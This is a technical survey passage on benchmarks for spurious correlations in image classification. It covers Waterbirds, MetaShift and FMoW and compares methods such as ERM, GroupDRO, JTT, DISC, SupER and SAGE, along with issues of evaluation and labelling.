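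DISC then looks for concepts whose influence varies within the training data:

1. Train a model with ERM and use its features and predictions to divide the pictures of each class into clusters. Combine clusters from different classes into environments.
2. In each environment, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. Comparing it with a concept's direction gives a score for how strongly that environment ties the concept to each class.
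3. Assign the concept to the class with the highest total score, and take the variance of that class's scores across environments as the concept's sensitivity.

Suppose that "bed" scores 0.9 for cats in one environment and 0.1 in another, while "curtain" scores 0.7 and 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The variances are 0.16 and 0.04. If these are the only concepts assigned to cats, DISC draws images of beds 80% of the time and images of curtains 20% of the time. It blends them into pictures of the other class, dogs, and leaves the labels unchanged:

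$$x'=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x_{\mathrm{concept}},\qquad y'=y$$

Beds then appear with both dogs and cats, so they become a less useful cue. DISC recalculates the sensitivities every epoch, because suppressing one cue can make the model rely more on another. Choosing concepts at random worked less well in the paper's tests, which suggests that the sensitivity scores add a benefit beyond the extra variety in the pictures.

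DISC needs the spurious cue to vary within a class. If every cat in the training set were on a bed, DISC could not separate the bed from the cat. The concept bank must also contain the spurious cue or something similar. With the concepts "bamboo" and "forest" removed, DISC found "canopy" instead and lost only 0.9 points on Waterbirds. The generated images may be biased, and learning the concept directions takes extra computation.

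DISC generally uses no group labels in training, but its authors choose suitable categories of concepts for each dataset, which requires some idea of what might go wrong. On Waterbirds, they also upweight the small groups because the imbalance is so extreme. The Waterbirds result therefore uses group labels, and part of the gain may come from upweighting.

Blending in concept images adds variety, like other augmentation, which can raise average accuracy. It also weakens cues that help on most pictures in the training mixture, which lowers the adjusted average. The net effect depends on how reliable the cue was and how much the original model overfitted.

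## Waterbirds: birds pasted on land and water

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that also marks which pixels belong to the bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. The waterbird class contains seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and terns, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other species count as landbirds.

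Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's own division into training and test pictures, and moved a random fifth of the training pictures to a validation set. They then chose how often each kind of bird appeared on each background:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
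| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set and 22% of the test set, so almost all of the shift between the two sets is in the backgrounds. In a stricter version, Waterbirds-100%, the training set contains only 1,101 waterbirds on water and 3,694 landbirds on land. The validation and test sets still contain all four groups.

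### The original GroupDRO and JTT results

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with GroupDRO on a pretrained ResNet-50, without data augmentation. The table gives their results in percent, and the averages are adjusted.

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | GroupDRO, average | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 300 epochs | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
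| Usual penalty, one epoch | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Strong penalty, correction for group size | – | – | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| Best model from a wider search | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

The limits on training that help GroupDRO hurt ERM. After one epoch, GroupDRO leads by 79 points in worst-group accuracy, mostly because ERM has hardly begun to recognise waterbirds on land. The last row is a fairer comparison because each method uses its own best settings. GroupDRO leads there by 27.7 points in worst-group accuracy, but its adjusted average accuracy is 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

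Most of that lead comes from weighting the groups equally. In the same search, upweighting reached 88.0% on the worst group and 95.1% on average. GroupDRO's changing weights and its correction for group size raised worst-group accuracy by a further 3.4 points and lowered average accuracy by another 1.6 points.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues reached 86.7% on the worst group and 93.3% on average with JTT, without group labels on the training pictures. They trained the first stage for 60 epochs and set λ_up to 100. CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure, which also need no group labels for training, reached 75.9% and 78.0% on the worst group. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* later listed JTT's worst-group accuracy as 86.4%, and Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) listed it as 83.8% in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with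 Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, both within about three points of the original result.

JTT's measured gain depends on which ERM baseline it is compared with. Liu and colleagues trained an ERM model that scored 72.6% on the worst group, and they took GroupDRO's 91.4% from the earlier paper. On those figures, JTT gained 14 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO. Against the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported for ERM, the same JTT model would have gained 23 points and closed 83% of the gap.

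### Why ERM's score differs between papers

Published worst-group accuracies for tuned ERM models on Waterbirds vary by about ten points. Jo and colleagues report 62.6%, Sagawa and colleagues 63.7%, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* 64.9%, Yang and colleagues 69.1% and Liu and colleagues 72.6%.

The strength of regularization and the number of training epochs can have a much larger effect than that. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 63.7% depending on these two settings.

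The score used for model selection also affects worst-group accuracy. JTT, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure all did much better when Liu and colleagues tuned them for worst-group instead of average accuracy. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.9% for CVaR DRO and from 44.1% to 78.0% for Learning from Failure. Tuning for the average typically led to weaker penalties and longer training. A paper that tunes its own method for the worst group and its baseline for the average would therefore exaggerate the method's benefit.

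Neither explanation accounts for the gap between 63.7% and 72.6%. Liu and colleagues used Sagawa and colleagues' released code, searched the same three combinations of learning rate and penalty, and also selected the model by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The one clear difference is that they used a batch size of 64 images instead of 128. Either batch size matters a great deal or much of the nine-point gap is chance. Neither paper reports how much results vary between runs, which would help determine which is right.

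Some authors now run ERM without using group labels at all. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses the model from the last epoch for ERM and the other methods that use no group labels. For methods marked as using group labels, it allows selection of the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This rule is consistent, but it makes the paper's ERM baseline not comparable with the 72.6% of Liu and colleagues, who searched for the best epoch.

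GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy varies about as much as ERM's. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 82.2%, while *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 91.6%. The two papers were published a month apart. A new method that scored 88% would beat GroupDRO by almost six points in the first paper and lose to it in the second.

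### Does GroupDRO lower average accuracy?

In *Discover and Cure*, GroupDRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 5.2 points lower than ERM's (91.8% vs. 97.0%). But in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, it is 2.5 points higher (93.2% vs. 90.7%).

Sagawa and colleagues published the same 97.0% figure as an adjusted average. A test-weighted average that high is implausible because ERM models misclassify so many landbirds on water. The 91.8% for GroupDRO is presumably also an adjusted average, since it is in the same column.

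The 90.7% average must be weighted differently. If this ERM model did as well on the usual backgrounds as the one trained by Liu and colleagues, and scored only 64.9% on both rare groups, its adjusted average would still be almost 97%. A group-balanced average of 90.7% is also unlikely, because the other three groups would have to average 99.3%. That leaves the test-weighted average, which fits the usual pattern of ERM's errors.

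The published results of Liu and colleagues allow a more direct test, because they give ERM's accuracy on each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 73.3% for landbirds on water, 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water. With training shares as weights, these average 97.3%, which is the figure in their main table. With test counts, they average 85.9%. The corresponding averages for JTT and GroupDRO cannot be lower than their worst groups, so the ranking changes without any new experiment:

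| Method | Adjusted average | Test-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 85.9% |
| JTT | 93.3% | at least 86.7% |
| GroupDRO | 93.5% | at least 91.4% |

GroupDRO therefore lowers accuracy on pictures with the training set's mix of groups but raises the same models' accuracy on the evenly split test set.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, upweighting (94.5%) and DFR (93.6%) also have higher averages than ERM (90.7%). JTT (89.5%) and IRM (89.4%) have lower averages than ERM but do better on the worst group, so they must have lost accuracy on some of the larger groups.

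A method can raise worst-group accuracy without lowering the adjusted average much. Jo and colleagues, who state that they weight by training group sizes, list a version of DFR that refits the last layer on training pictures. It scores 90.2% on the worst group and 97.0% on average, compared with 62.6% and 97.3% for ERM. GroupDRO scores about the same on the worst group, 90.6%, but only 92.7% on average. The choice of weights explains why the effect on average accuracy changes sign between papers, but the methods also differ in how much accuracy they lose on the common groups.

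### Mislabelled birds

Some landbirds in Waterbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds. *MaskTune* (2022), a paper on a method that masks the parts of a picture a model relies on, reported the error and attributed it to similar species names. The paper also reported unsuitable background photographs and released a corrected dataset.

Jo and colleagues name the three species: the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. All three names contain "tern", and terns are on the list of waterbirds, so a text search of the species names probably caused the mistake.

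Mislabelling three of the 200 species has a noticeable effect because waterbirds are the rarer label. CUB has about 29 test pictures per species, so roughly 87 of the 1,284 test pictures labelled as waterbirds, or 7%, have the wrong label. A model that recognised every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds on land. A model could score higher only by learning the wrong labels, which is possible because the training set contains them too.

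Jo and colleagues ran into the problem when a harder test produced better scores. They were studying what happens if the pictures within a group change between training and testing. GroupDRO protects against changes in the groups' proportions, but it assumes that the few training pictures of a rare group are typical of that group. Their method drops this assumption by letting the features of each picture move a short distance in whatever direction raises the loss most:

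$$\min_{\theta}\max_{q}\sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert\le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}}\ell(z',y)\Big]$$

Here z(x) stands for the features that enter the last layer, and ε sets how far they may move. This distance is smaller for larger groups, so it is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to GroupDRO.

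A version of Waterbirds built to test the method has only waterfowl as its waterbirds on land in training, and only seabirds in testing. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% on the original to 91.7% on this version, although the new version should have been harder. The new version leaves the three mislabelled species out of the waterbirds on land, because they are neither waterfowl nor seabirds.

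Jo and colleagues then corrected the labels in the original dataset and repeated the comparison over three runs:

| Worst-group accuracy | Original labels | Corrected labels | Waterfowl in training, seabirds in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 90.6 ± 0.2% | 94.1 ± 0.6% | 91.7 ± 0.3% |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | 90.8 ± 0.2% | 95.1 ± 0.4% | 93.7 ± 0.2% |

With the labels corrected, the harder version does give lower scores. Correcting the labels raised GroupDRO's score by 3.5 points, far more than the new method's 0.2-point lead over GroupDRO on the original labels. Differences of a point or two between leading methods on the original dataset may therefore partly reflect how each handles meadowlarks labelled as waterbirds. The new method's lead grows to 1.0 point on the corrected labels and 2.0 points on the harder version, so the original benchmark may also have hidden a real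 improvement.

### Guiding a model with the word "bird"

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* proposes SupER, which tries to focus a network on the bird without using group labels. It uses CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with captions. For each training picture, SupER finds the regions CLIP uses to match the picture to the phrase "a bird". It then trains an encoder whose features are split into two parts, with a penalty that pushes one part towards those regions and the other towards the rest of the picture. Each part has its own classifier during training, but only the classifier for the bird regions makes the final predictions.

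The word "bird" fits waterbirds and landbirds equally well, so CLIP does not provide the class labels. Its labels would be unreliable anyway, because its worst-group accuracy is 41.6% when used directly and 70.2% after fine-tuning.

SupER reached 84.4 ± 2.3% on the worst group of the ordinary dataset, below GroupDRO (87.2%) and DFR (89.7%) in the same table. Its advantage appears on Waterbirds-100%:

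| Method | Worst group, ordinary Waterbirds | Worst group, Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| GroupDRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |

That version has no rare groups for GroupDRO to give more weight. DFR's low score is more surprising, because the validation set still has 133 waterbirds on land that it could use to fit a new last layer. The experimenters probably refitted the layer on training pictures instead.

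SupER depends heavily on the chosen word. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered its worst-group accuracy by 29 points on the ordinary dataset and by 45 points on Waterbirds-100%, but using "waterfowl" lowered it by less than one point on either. SupER also still uses some group labels, because training stops at the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

The paper also includes a reference model that was both trained (with ERM) and tested on pictures with the background removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, lower than that of several competing methods. The authors describe the reference as a ceiling and suggest that the methods that scored higher may have overfitted the benchmark.

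One simpler explanation is that removing the background does not correct the shortage of waterbirds in training, whereas upweighting and GroupDRO also balance the two labels. The ERM model that Kirichenko and colleagues tested on plain grey backgrounds scored 93.7%, so a network can learn enough from the bird alone to score above 85.6%.

### The best recent results

Recent papers, such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), usually sort methods by the group labels they need. The table below lists leading scores on the original labels from papers published in 2025 and 2026, with SupER for comparison. The figures for DFR and GroupDRO come from *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. The figure for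 MAPLE, which learns a weight for each training picture, comes from *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Validation, including to fit the last layer | 92.3 ± 0.4% |
| MAPLE | Validation | 91.7% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.6 ± 1.3% |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | Training and validation | 90.8 ± 0.2% |
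| SupER | Validation, to decide when to stop | 84.4 ± 2.3% |

The best of these is less than one point above the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for GroupDRO in 2019, and close to the roughly 93% that a perfect bird classifier would score on the mislabelled test set. Methods that can use group labels can therefore improve very little on the original dataset, and a score well above 93% would suggest that a model had learned the labelling errors. With corrected labels, scores could still rise about five points above the 95.1% of Jo and colleagues.

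Methods have much more room for improvement when the training set lacks the rare groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* removed those groups from training, and GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6%.

The strongest result in that setting comes from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which starts from vision-language models, trained on pictures paired with text, and trains them further to make their features insensitive to the background. Its method, BAP, keeps worst-group accuracy above 90% on both ordinary Waterbirds and Waterbirds-100%, without labels for the rare groups. Some of this accuracy may come from the extra data. With one of the models, SigLIP 2, a control trained on matching data beat BAP on the ordinary dataset, but the control's accuracy fell on Waterbirds-100% while BAP's hardly changed. Larger-scale pretraining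 may also explain part of BAP's lead over methods that start from a ResNet-50.

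## MetaShift: cats and dogs in different surroundings

MetaShift consists of ordinary photographs, whereas every Waterbirds picture is a montage. Liang and Zou (2022) built it from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs with a list of the objects in each one. They sorted the photographs of each class by what else appears in them, so "cat with sink" and "cat with fence" are separate sets. Some sets instead share a general setting, such as indoors, or a property of the object, such as its colour. MetaShift has 12,868 sets in 410 classes, averaging about 200 photographs per set.

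Researchers can train on some sets and test on others, so the collection can supply many benchmarks. Papers on worst-group accuracy use the name "MetaShift" for two of them, both with cats and dogs. In one, the test photographs show surroundings that never occur in training. In the other, both animals appear indoors and outdoors in training, but in unequal numbers.

### Measuring how far apart two contexts are

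The collection comes with a measure of how much two contexts differ, which lets researchers make a test easier or harder. Liang and Zou calculate it separately for each class:

1. Put all photographs of the class that share a tag into one set, and drop sets below a minimum size, such as 25.
2. Link two sets if they have enough photographs in common.
3. Give each set a position, so that strongly linked sets lie close together.
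4. Take the straight-line distance d between two positions.

The strength of a link is the overlap coefficient:

$$\operatorname{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

Suppose that 100 photographs show a cat with a sink, 40 show a cat with a faucet, and 30 show a cat with both. (These numbers are invented.) The overlap is 30/40, or 0.75. After dropping weak links, for instance those below 0.1, the method chooses the positions z that minimize

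$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2$$

Here A_ij is the strength of the link between sets i and j, so placing two strongly linked sets far apart is penalized. The positions must average zero and keep a fixed spread, since otherwise all the sets would collapse onto a single point. Two sets with no photographs in common can still lie close together if both overlap with a third.

For their experiments, Liang and Zou first merged similar sets and gave each merged set the average position of its parts, weighted by their size. One photograph can belong to several sets, so anyone building a test also has to remove training photographs that are also in the test set.

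### Testing in unseen contexts

In the original version of this test, the training cats always appear with sofas or beds, and the test photographs show 129 dogs with shelves. Liang and Zou made the test harder by changing only the surroundings of the training dogs. They used cabinets and beds, then bags and boxes, then benches and bikes, and finally boats and surfboards, keeping the training set at 400 photographs. The distance d measures how far the training dogs' contexts are from dogs with shelves. As d grows, the training dogs' surroundings change from indoor to outdoor, so the surroundings of a dog beside a shelf look more like those of the training cats than those of the training dogs.

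At the greatest distance, an ERM model classified only 24.0% of the test dogs correctly and mistook the rest for cats. Guessing would be expected to get 50% right. IRM did best, at 34.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the test set contained no cats. A model that always answered "dog" would have scored 100%, so a method could improve its score simply by answering "dog" more often.

*Discover and Cure* uses a version that closes this loophole by testing both animals with shelves. It takes the third pair of contexts for the dogs, benches and bikes:

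| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with sofa | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat with bed | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog with bench | 145 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog with bike | 367 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat with shelf | 0 | 34 | 201 |
| Dog with shelf | 0 | 47 | 259 |
| Total | 1,123 | 81 | 460 |

If a model took every indoor animal for a cat, its average accuracy would be 44% but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

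The shelf is only one possible test context for dogs. MetaShift's documentation, *Getting Started*, also lists sofas, grass, vehicles and caps. Dogs with sofas would probably be harder to classify than dogs with shelves, because sofas are associated with cats in training, while shelves are associated with neither label.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* runs the two-animal test at all four distances. The training cats, validation set and test set stay the same. The table compares the paper's worst-group results for ERM and SupER with the earlier ERM results on dogs alone.

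| Dogs' training contexts | d | Training dogs | ERM, earlier dogs-only test | ERM, worst group | SupER, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets, beds | 0.44 | 558 | 84.4% | 78.8 ± 1.0% | 79.8 ± 3.6% |
| Bags, boxes | 0.71 | 395 | 60.5% | 75.8 ± 0.8% | 78.4 ± 1.9% |
| Benches, bikes | 1.12 | 512 | 35.7% | 61.9 ± 5.9% | 77.6 ± 2.1% |
| Boats, surfboards | 1.43 | 777 | 24.0% | 52.6 ± 2.6% | 71.4 ± 2.1% |

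ERM performs worse as distance increases in both tests. The number of training dogs also varies in the later test, but this is unlikely to explain the decline. The training set with the greatest distance has the most dogs, and extra dogs should make a model less likely to call a dog a cat. The easiest version has a separate advantage because beds appear with both animals in training, which makes them a weak cue.

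The ranking of methods also depends on the distance. CnC, which trains a network to produce similar features for pictures of the same class that a first model treated differently, had the highest worst-group accuracy at the smallest distance (81.1%) and the lowest at the greatest (49.6%). At the greatest distance, SupER led the best competing method in the comparison by 11.9 points. SupER uses CLIP to help locate the animal, and the best weight for this guidance rose with distance. This makes sense, since the training photographs contain less information about which part of the picture matters as the distance grows.

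The distance is useful for ordering the versions of one task, but it doesn't measure difficulty across tasks. Liang and Zou also trained models to tell elephants from horses. At a distance of 1.44, ERM still classified 72.9% of the test horses correctly, about three times its score for dogs at almost the same distance. ERM was the best of five methods at the smallest distance in all four of their tasks. At the greatest distance, IRM was best in two tasks, GroupDRO in one and CDANN in one. (CDANN trains features that make it hard for a second network to tell which domain a picture comes from.)

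### Cats indoors, dogs outdoors

In the second test, the spurious cue is the general setting of the photograph. Most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the rare groups. Liang and Zou kept the training set at 1,700 photographs and reduced the rare groups' combined share from 12% (about 204 photographs) to 6% (about 102) and then 1% (about 17). At 12%, a classifier that used only the setting would get 88% of the training set right, and at 1% it would get 99% right. The test set has 576 photographs, divided equally among the four groups.

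| Method | Average, 12% rare | Average, 6% | Average, 1% | Worst group, 12% rare | Worst group, 6% | Worst group, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| IRM | 82.5% | 83.0% | 77.3% | 72.9% | 71.5% | 52.8% |
| GroupDRO | 83.7% | 81.8% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 57.6% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 81.6% | 75.5% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 59.7% |
| CDANN | 83.6% | 81.0% | 77.4% | 75.0% | 70.1% | 62.5% |

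Liang and Zou conclude that the other methods typically beat ERM on the worst group. This has weak support, since those methods win seven of the twelve comparisons and tie one. Some differences are also tiny. With 144 test photographs per group, GroupDRO's 1.4-point deficit to ERM at 12% amounts to two photographs. Every worst-group score is a multiple of 1/144, which is consistent with single training runs.

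The ERM baseline may also be stronger than usual, because the experiments used DomainBed, a shared code library, with its default settings. Liang and Zou note that DomainBed's version of ERM samples the smaller training domains more often, which mildly upweights them.

Yang and colleagues use a larger version of the indoor/outdoor test, with 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test photographs. The largest training group has 789 photographs and the smallest has 196. When the group labels were known, their results included:

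| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.3% | 82.6% |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| IRM | 91.8% | 83.0% |
| JTT | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| LISA | 89.5% | 84.1% |

On MetaShift, most methods score within a few points of each other. GroupDRO gains three points in worst-group accuracy and loses 0.3 in average accuracy, while LISA gains 1.5 and loses 1.8. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO beat ERM by almost 28 points on the worst group.

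The group sizes probably explain much of the contrast. ERM gives the largest group about four times as much weight as the smallest in this version of MetaShift, compared with 62 times in Waterbirds. The rarest group also has nearly 200 examples, so an ordinary network has a reasonable chance of learning it, and the other methods have less to correct.

Two papers that both use the indoor/outdoor test may still have different data. The script in MetaShift's documentation lets users set the number of photographs in the rare groups, which changes the strength of the spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% for ERM, while Liang and Zou reported between 56.2% and 71.5%.

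### Why the two tests need separate rankings

Reweighting the training groups can remove the spurious correlation in the indoor/outdoor test. If all four groups count equally, cats and dogs carry equal weight both indoors and outdoors, so the setting no longer predicts the label. Upweighting, GroupDRO and JTT all rely on this kind of reweighting.

No choice of weights can do this in the version with sofas, beds, benches and bikes. However much weight the dogs receive, every training animal on a bed is still a cat:

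$$P(\text{cat}\mid\text{bed})=1$$

GroupDRO can give images with sofas as much weight as images with beds, but nothing in the training set favors classifying by the animal over classifying by the furniture. A better model needs another source for that preference, which may be pretrained features, a model such as CLIP, or additional images. The indoor/outdoor test therefore mostly measures how well a method uses rare examples, while the unseen-context test measures how well it works without them.

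Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest of four accuracies in the indoor/outdoor test but the lower of two in the unseen-context test. Plain ERM's worst-group accuracy is 82.6% in the indoor/outdoor test and about 62% in the harder unseen-context test. In a combined ranking, ERM's indoor/outdoor score would place above every method's unseen-context score.

The ranking of methods also differs between the two setups. LISA has higher worst-group accuracy than ERM in the indoor/outdoor results of Yang and colleagues, but lower in the unseen-context results of *Discover and Cure*.

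Readers can usually identify the version by the size of its test set, which is 460 images for the unseen-context test with both animals and 576 or 874 for the indoor/outdoor tests above.

### SAGE and other recent results

The highest recent score on the unseen-context test with benches and bikes comes from a method called SAGE. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, generate extra training images of whatever is rare within each class, without any group labels. Their method has five steps:

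1. Compute CLIP features for the training photographs and cluster them within each class.
2. Adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion to the dataset, with a new word in its vocabulary for each cluster.
3. Merge clusters whose words have become very similar, then generate as many images as the training set contains, mostly from small clusters.
4. Train a classifier with ERM on the real and generated images together.
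5. Generate a small set with equal numbers from each merged cluster, and refit the last layer on it, as in DFR.

In step 3, a merged cluster G with N(G) photographs supplies this share of the new images:

$$P(G)=\frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'}1/N(G')}$$

If there were only two clusters, with 90 and 10 photographs, the smaller one would supply 90% of the new images.

SAGE reached 79.1% on the worst group and 82.3% on average, against 64.2% and 77.4% for ERM. The table compares SAGE with other results on the same version of the test. All the validation photographs show shelves, so a method that uses them is exposed before the test to a context that is supposed to be unseen. The validation group labels add little, since each group is one of the two classes.

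| Method | Use of the validation photographs | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | None | 82.3 ± 0.2% | 79.1 ± 1.8% |
| DaC | To select the model | 79.3 ± 0.1% | 78.3 ± 1.6% |
| SupER | To decide when to stop | – | 77.6 ± 2.1% |
| DFR | To fit the last layer | 77.5 ± 0.6% | 72.8 ± 0.6% |

SAGE leads DaC, which takes pictures apart and recombines the pieces, by only 0.8 points on the worst group. That is less than the standard deviation of either result over three runs, so the top three methods are too close to rank on worst-group accuracy. SAGE has a clearer lead over DaC on average accuracy and, more impressively, achieves it without any photographs of shelves. Its worst-group accuracy is 5.6 points above that of DISC, the best earlier method that Luo and colleagues list as using no group labels.

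The comparison is flawed because Luo and colleagues took the competing MetaShift scores from the DaC paper, but their training set has 1,024 photographs, 99 fewer than the version in *Discover and Cure*. Having fewer photographs would more likely have hurt SAGE than helped it, though the absence of those particular photographs could also have made the task easier.

Tests of SAGE's separate parts suggest that the choice of images matters more than their number. Adding the targeted images raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 70.3% before the last layer was refitted. Adding the same number of images generated by an unadapted Stable Diffusion, using the prompt "a photo of" and the name of the animal, raised it only to 65.6%.

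It is less clear what the targeted images correct. SAGE forms its clusters within each class, so it generates more images of unusual cats and unusual dogs but has no step for generating an image of a dog on a bed. The clusters also match the labelled contexts less well than in Waterbirds. On average, 72% of the photographs in a cluster share its most common context, compared with 94% in Waterbirds. Part of the benefit may therefore come from greater variety in general, including changes in pose or lighting.

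Worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer depends on the number of generated images. When the rest of the network was trained only on the original photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 62.6% with 44 generated images, 68.5% with 88 and 73.4% with 132. The first result is below ERM's 64.2%. A balanced set of 68 real photographs with shelves gave 69.5%, less than the largest generated set, which was almost twice as big. SAGE is meant for situations without validation photographs, where there would be no obvious way to tell that 132 images were better than 44.

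## FMoW: satellite images scored by world region

The groups in FMoW are world regions. Christie and colleagues released the original dataset, Functional Map of the World, in 2018, with more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned part of it into a benchmark. A model takes one colour image, reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, and assigns it to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping mall, road bridge or educational institution.

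The 76,863 training images date from before 2013, the 19,915 validation images from 2013 to 2015, and the 22,108 test images from 2016 or later. An extra test set of 11,327 images from before 2013 shows how well a model does without the change of period. The training, validation and test images come from different locations. Izmailov and colleagues give the number of images per region:

| Region | Training images | Validation images |
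|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34,816 (45%) | 7,732 (39%) |
| Americas | 20,973 (27%) | 6,562 (33%) |
| Asia | 17,809 (23%) | 4,121 (21%) |
| Oceania | 1,641 (2%) | 693 (3%) |
| Africa | 1,582 (2%) | 803 (4%) |

The remaining 42 training images belong to a region called "Other". *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) explains that images from this region count towards overall accuracy but not towards worst-region accuracy.

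### Is region a spurious feature?

Unlike Waterbirds and MetaShift, FMoW has no specified cue that a good model should ignore, only five regions to score separately. Izmailov and colleagues list region as the dataset's spurious attribute, but add that the aim is to do well on the small regions, not to ignore region.

Ignoring region could even lower accuracy. Koh and colleagues found that Africa has a very different mix of categories from other regions, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes. Suppose, using invented ratios, that recreational facilities are three times as common as such homes outside Africa and a third as common within it, and that an unclear image fits both categories equally well. The best guess is then "recreational facility" outside Africa and "home" within it, and each guess is right 75% of the time. A model that ignored region would guess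 "recreational facility" everywhere, because 98% of its training images come from outside Africa, and would be right about only 25% of the unclear African images.

The link between region and category is not causal, but it may well hold in the test set too, so it is not clearly a spurious correlation. FMoW probably does contain spurious correlations, such as one between a type of building and the landscape around it in Europe. But the benchmark doesn't label them, so a higher worst-region score shows only that accuracy has risen in the region where it was lowest, not that the model has stopped using a spurious cue.

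### Africa falls behind only on later images

Africa has the fewest training images, but this alone doesn't explain its low accuracy. The table gives ERM's results by region from Koh and colleagues:

| Region | Test images from before 2013 | Test images from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
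| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |

On images from the training period, Africa is one of the two regions with the highest accuracy. On later images, accuracy falls by 37 points in Africa and by 3 to 11 points in the other regions. Oceania has almost as few training images as Africa, yet it is still the best region in the later period. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with more data, while Africa may be more distinct and may have changed more. The model was accurate on Africa's unusual mix of categories before 2013, so that mix can't fully explain the drop unless it also changed. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop at that point.

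Much of the drop in accuracy on the later images comes from the change between training and test data, not from the difficulty of the images. Koh and colleagues tested this by training a model on as many images as the ordinary model, but with half of them from the later period. On the later test images, its worst-region accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary model, and its average accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 53.0%.

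The newer half of that training set probably also contained more African images. Africa's share rises from 2% of the training set to 4% of the validation set and roughly 12% of the test set. The test-set share is inferred from ERM's published accuracies, which are 32.3% on African images, about 55.7% on the rest and 53.0% on average. The 16-point gain may therefore reflect more African data as well as newer data.

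The 53.0% is a test-weighted average. The same regional accuracies give an adjusted average of 55.2% and a group-balanced average of 51.6%, so the choice of weights matters much less than on Waterbirds. It can still affect comparisons between papers. *Chaos Is a LADDER*, for example, reports both overall accuracy and the group-balanced average of the five regions.

### The WILDS baselines balanced years, not regions

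Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three other methods, using a DenseNet-121 (a standard image network) pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the validation images from 2013 to 2015 to choose the hyperparameters and when to stop training. The margins are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

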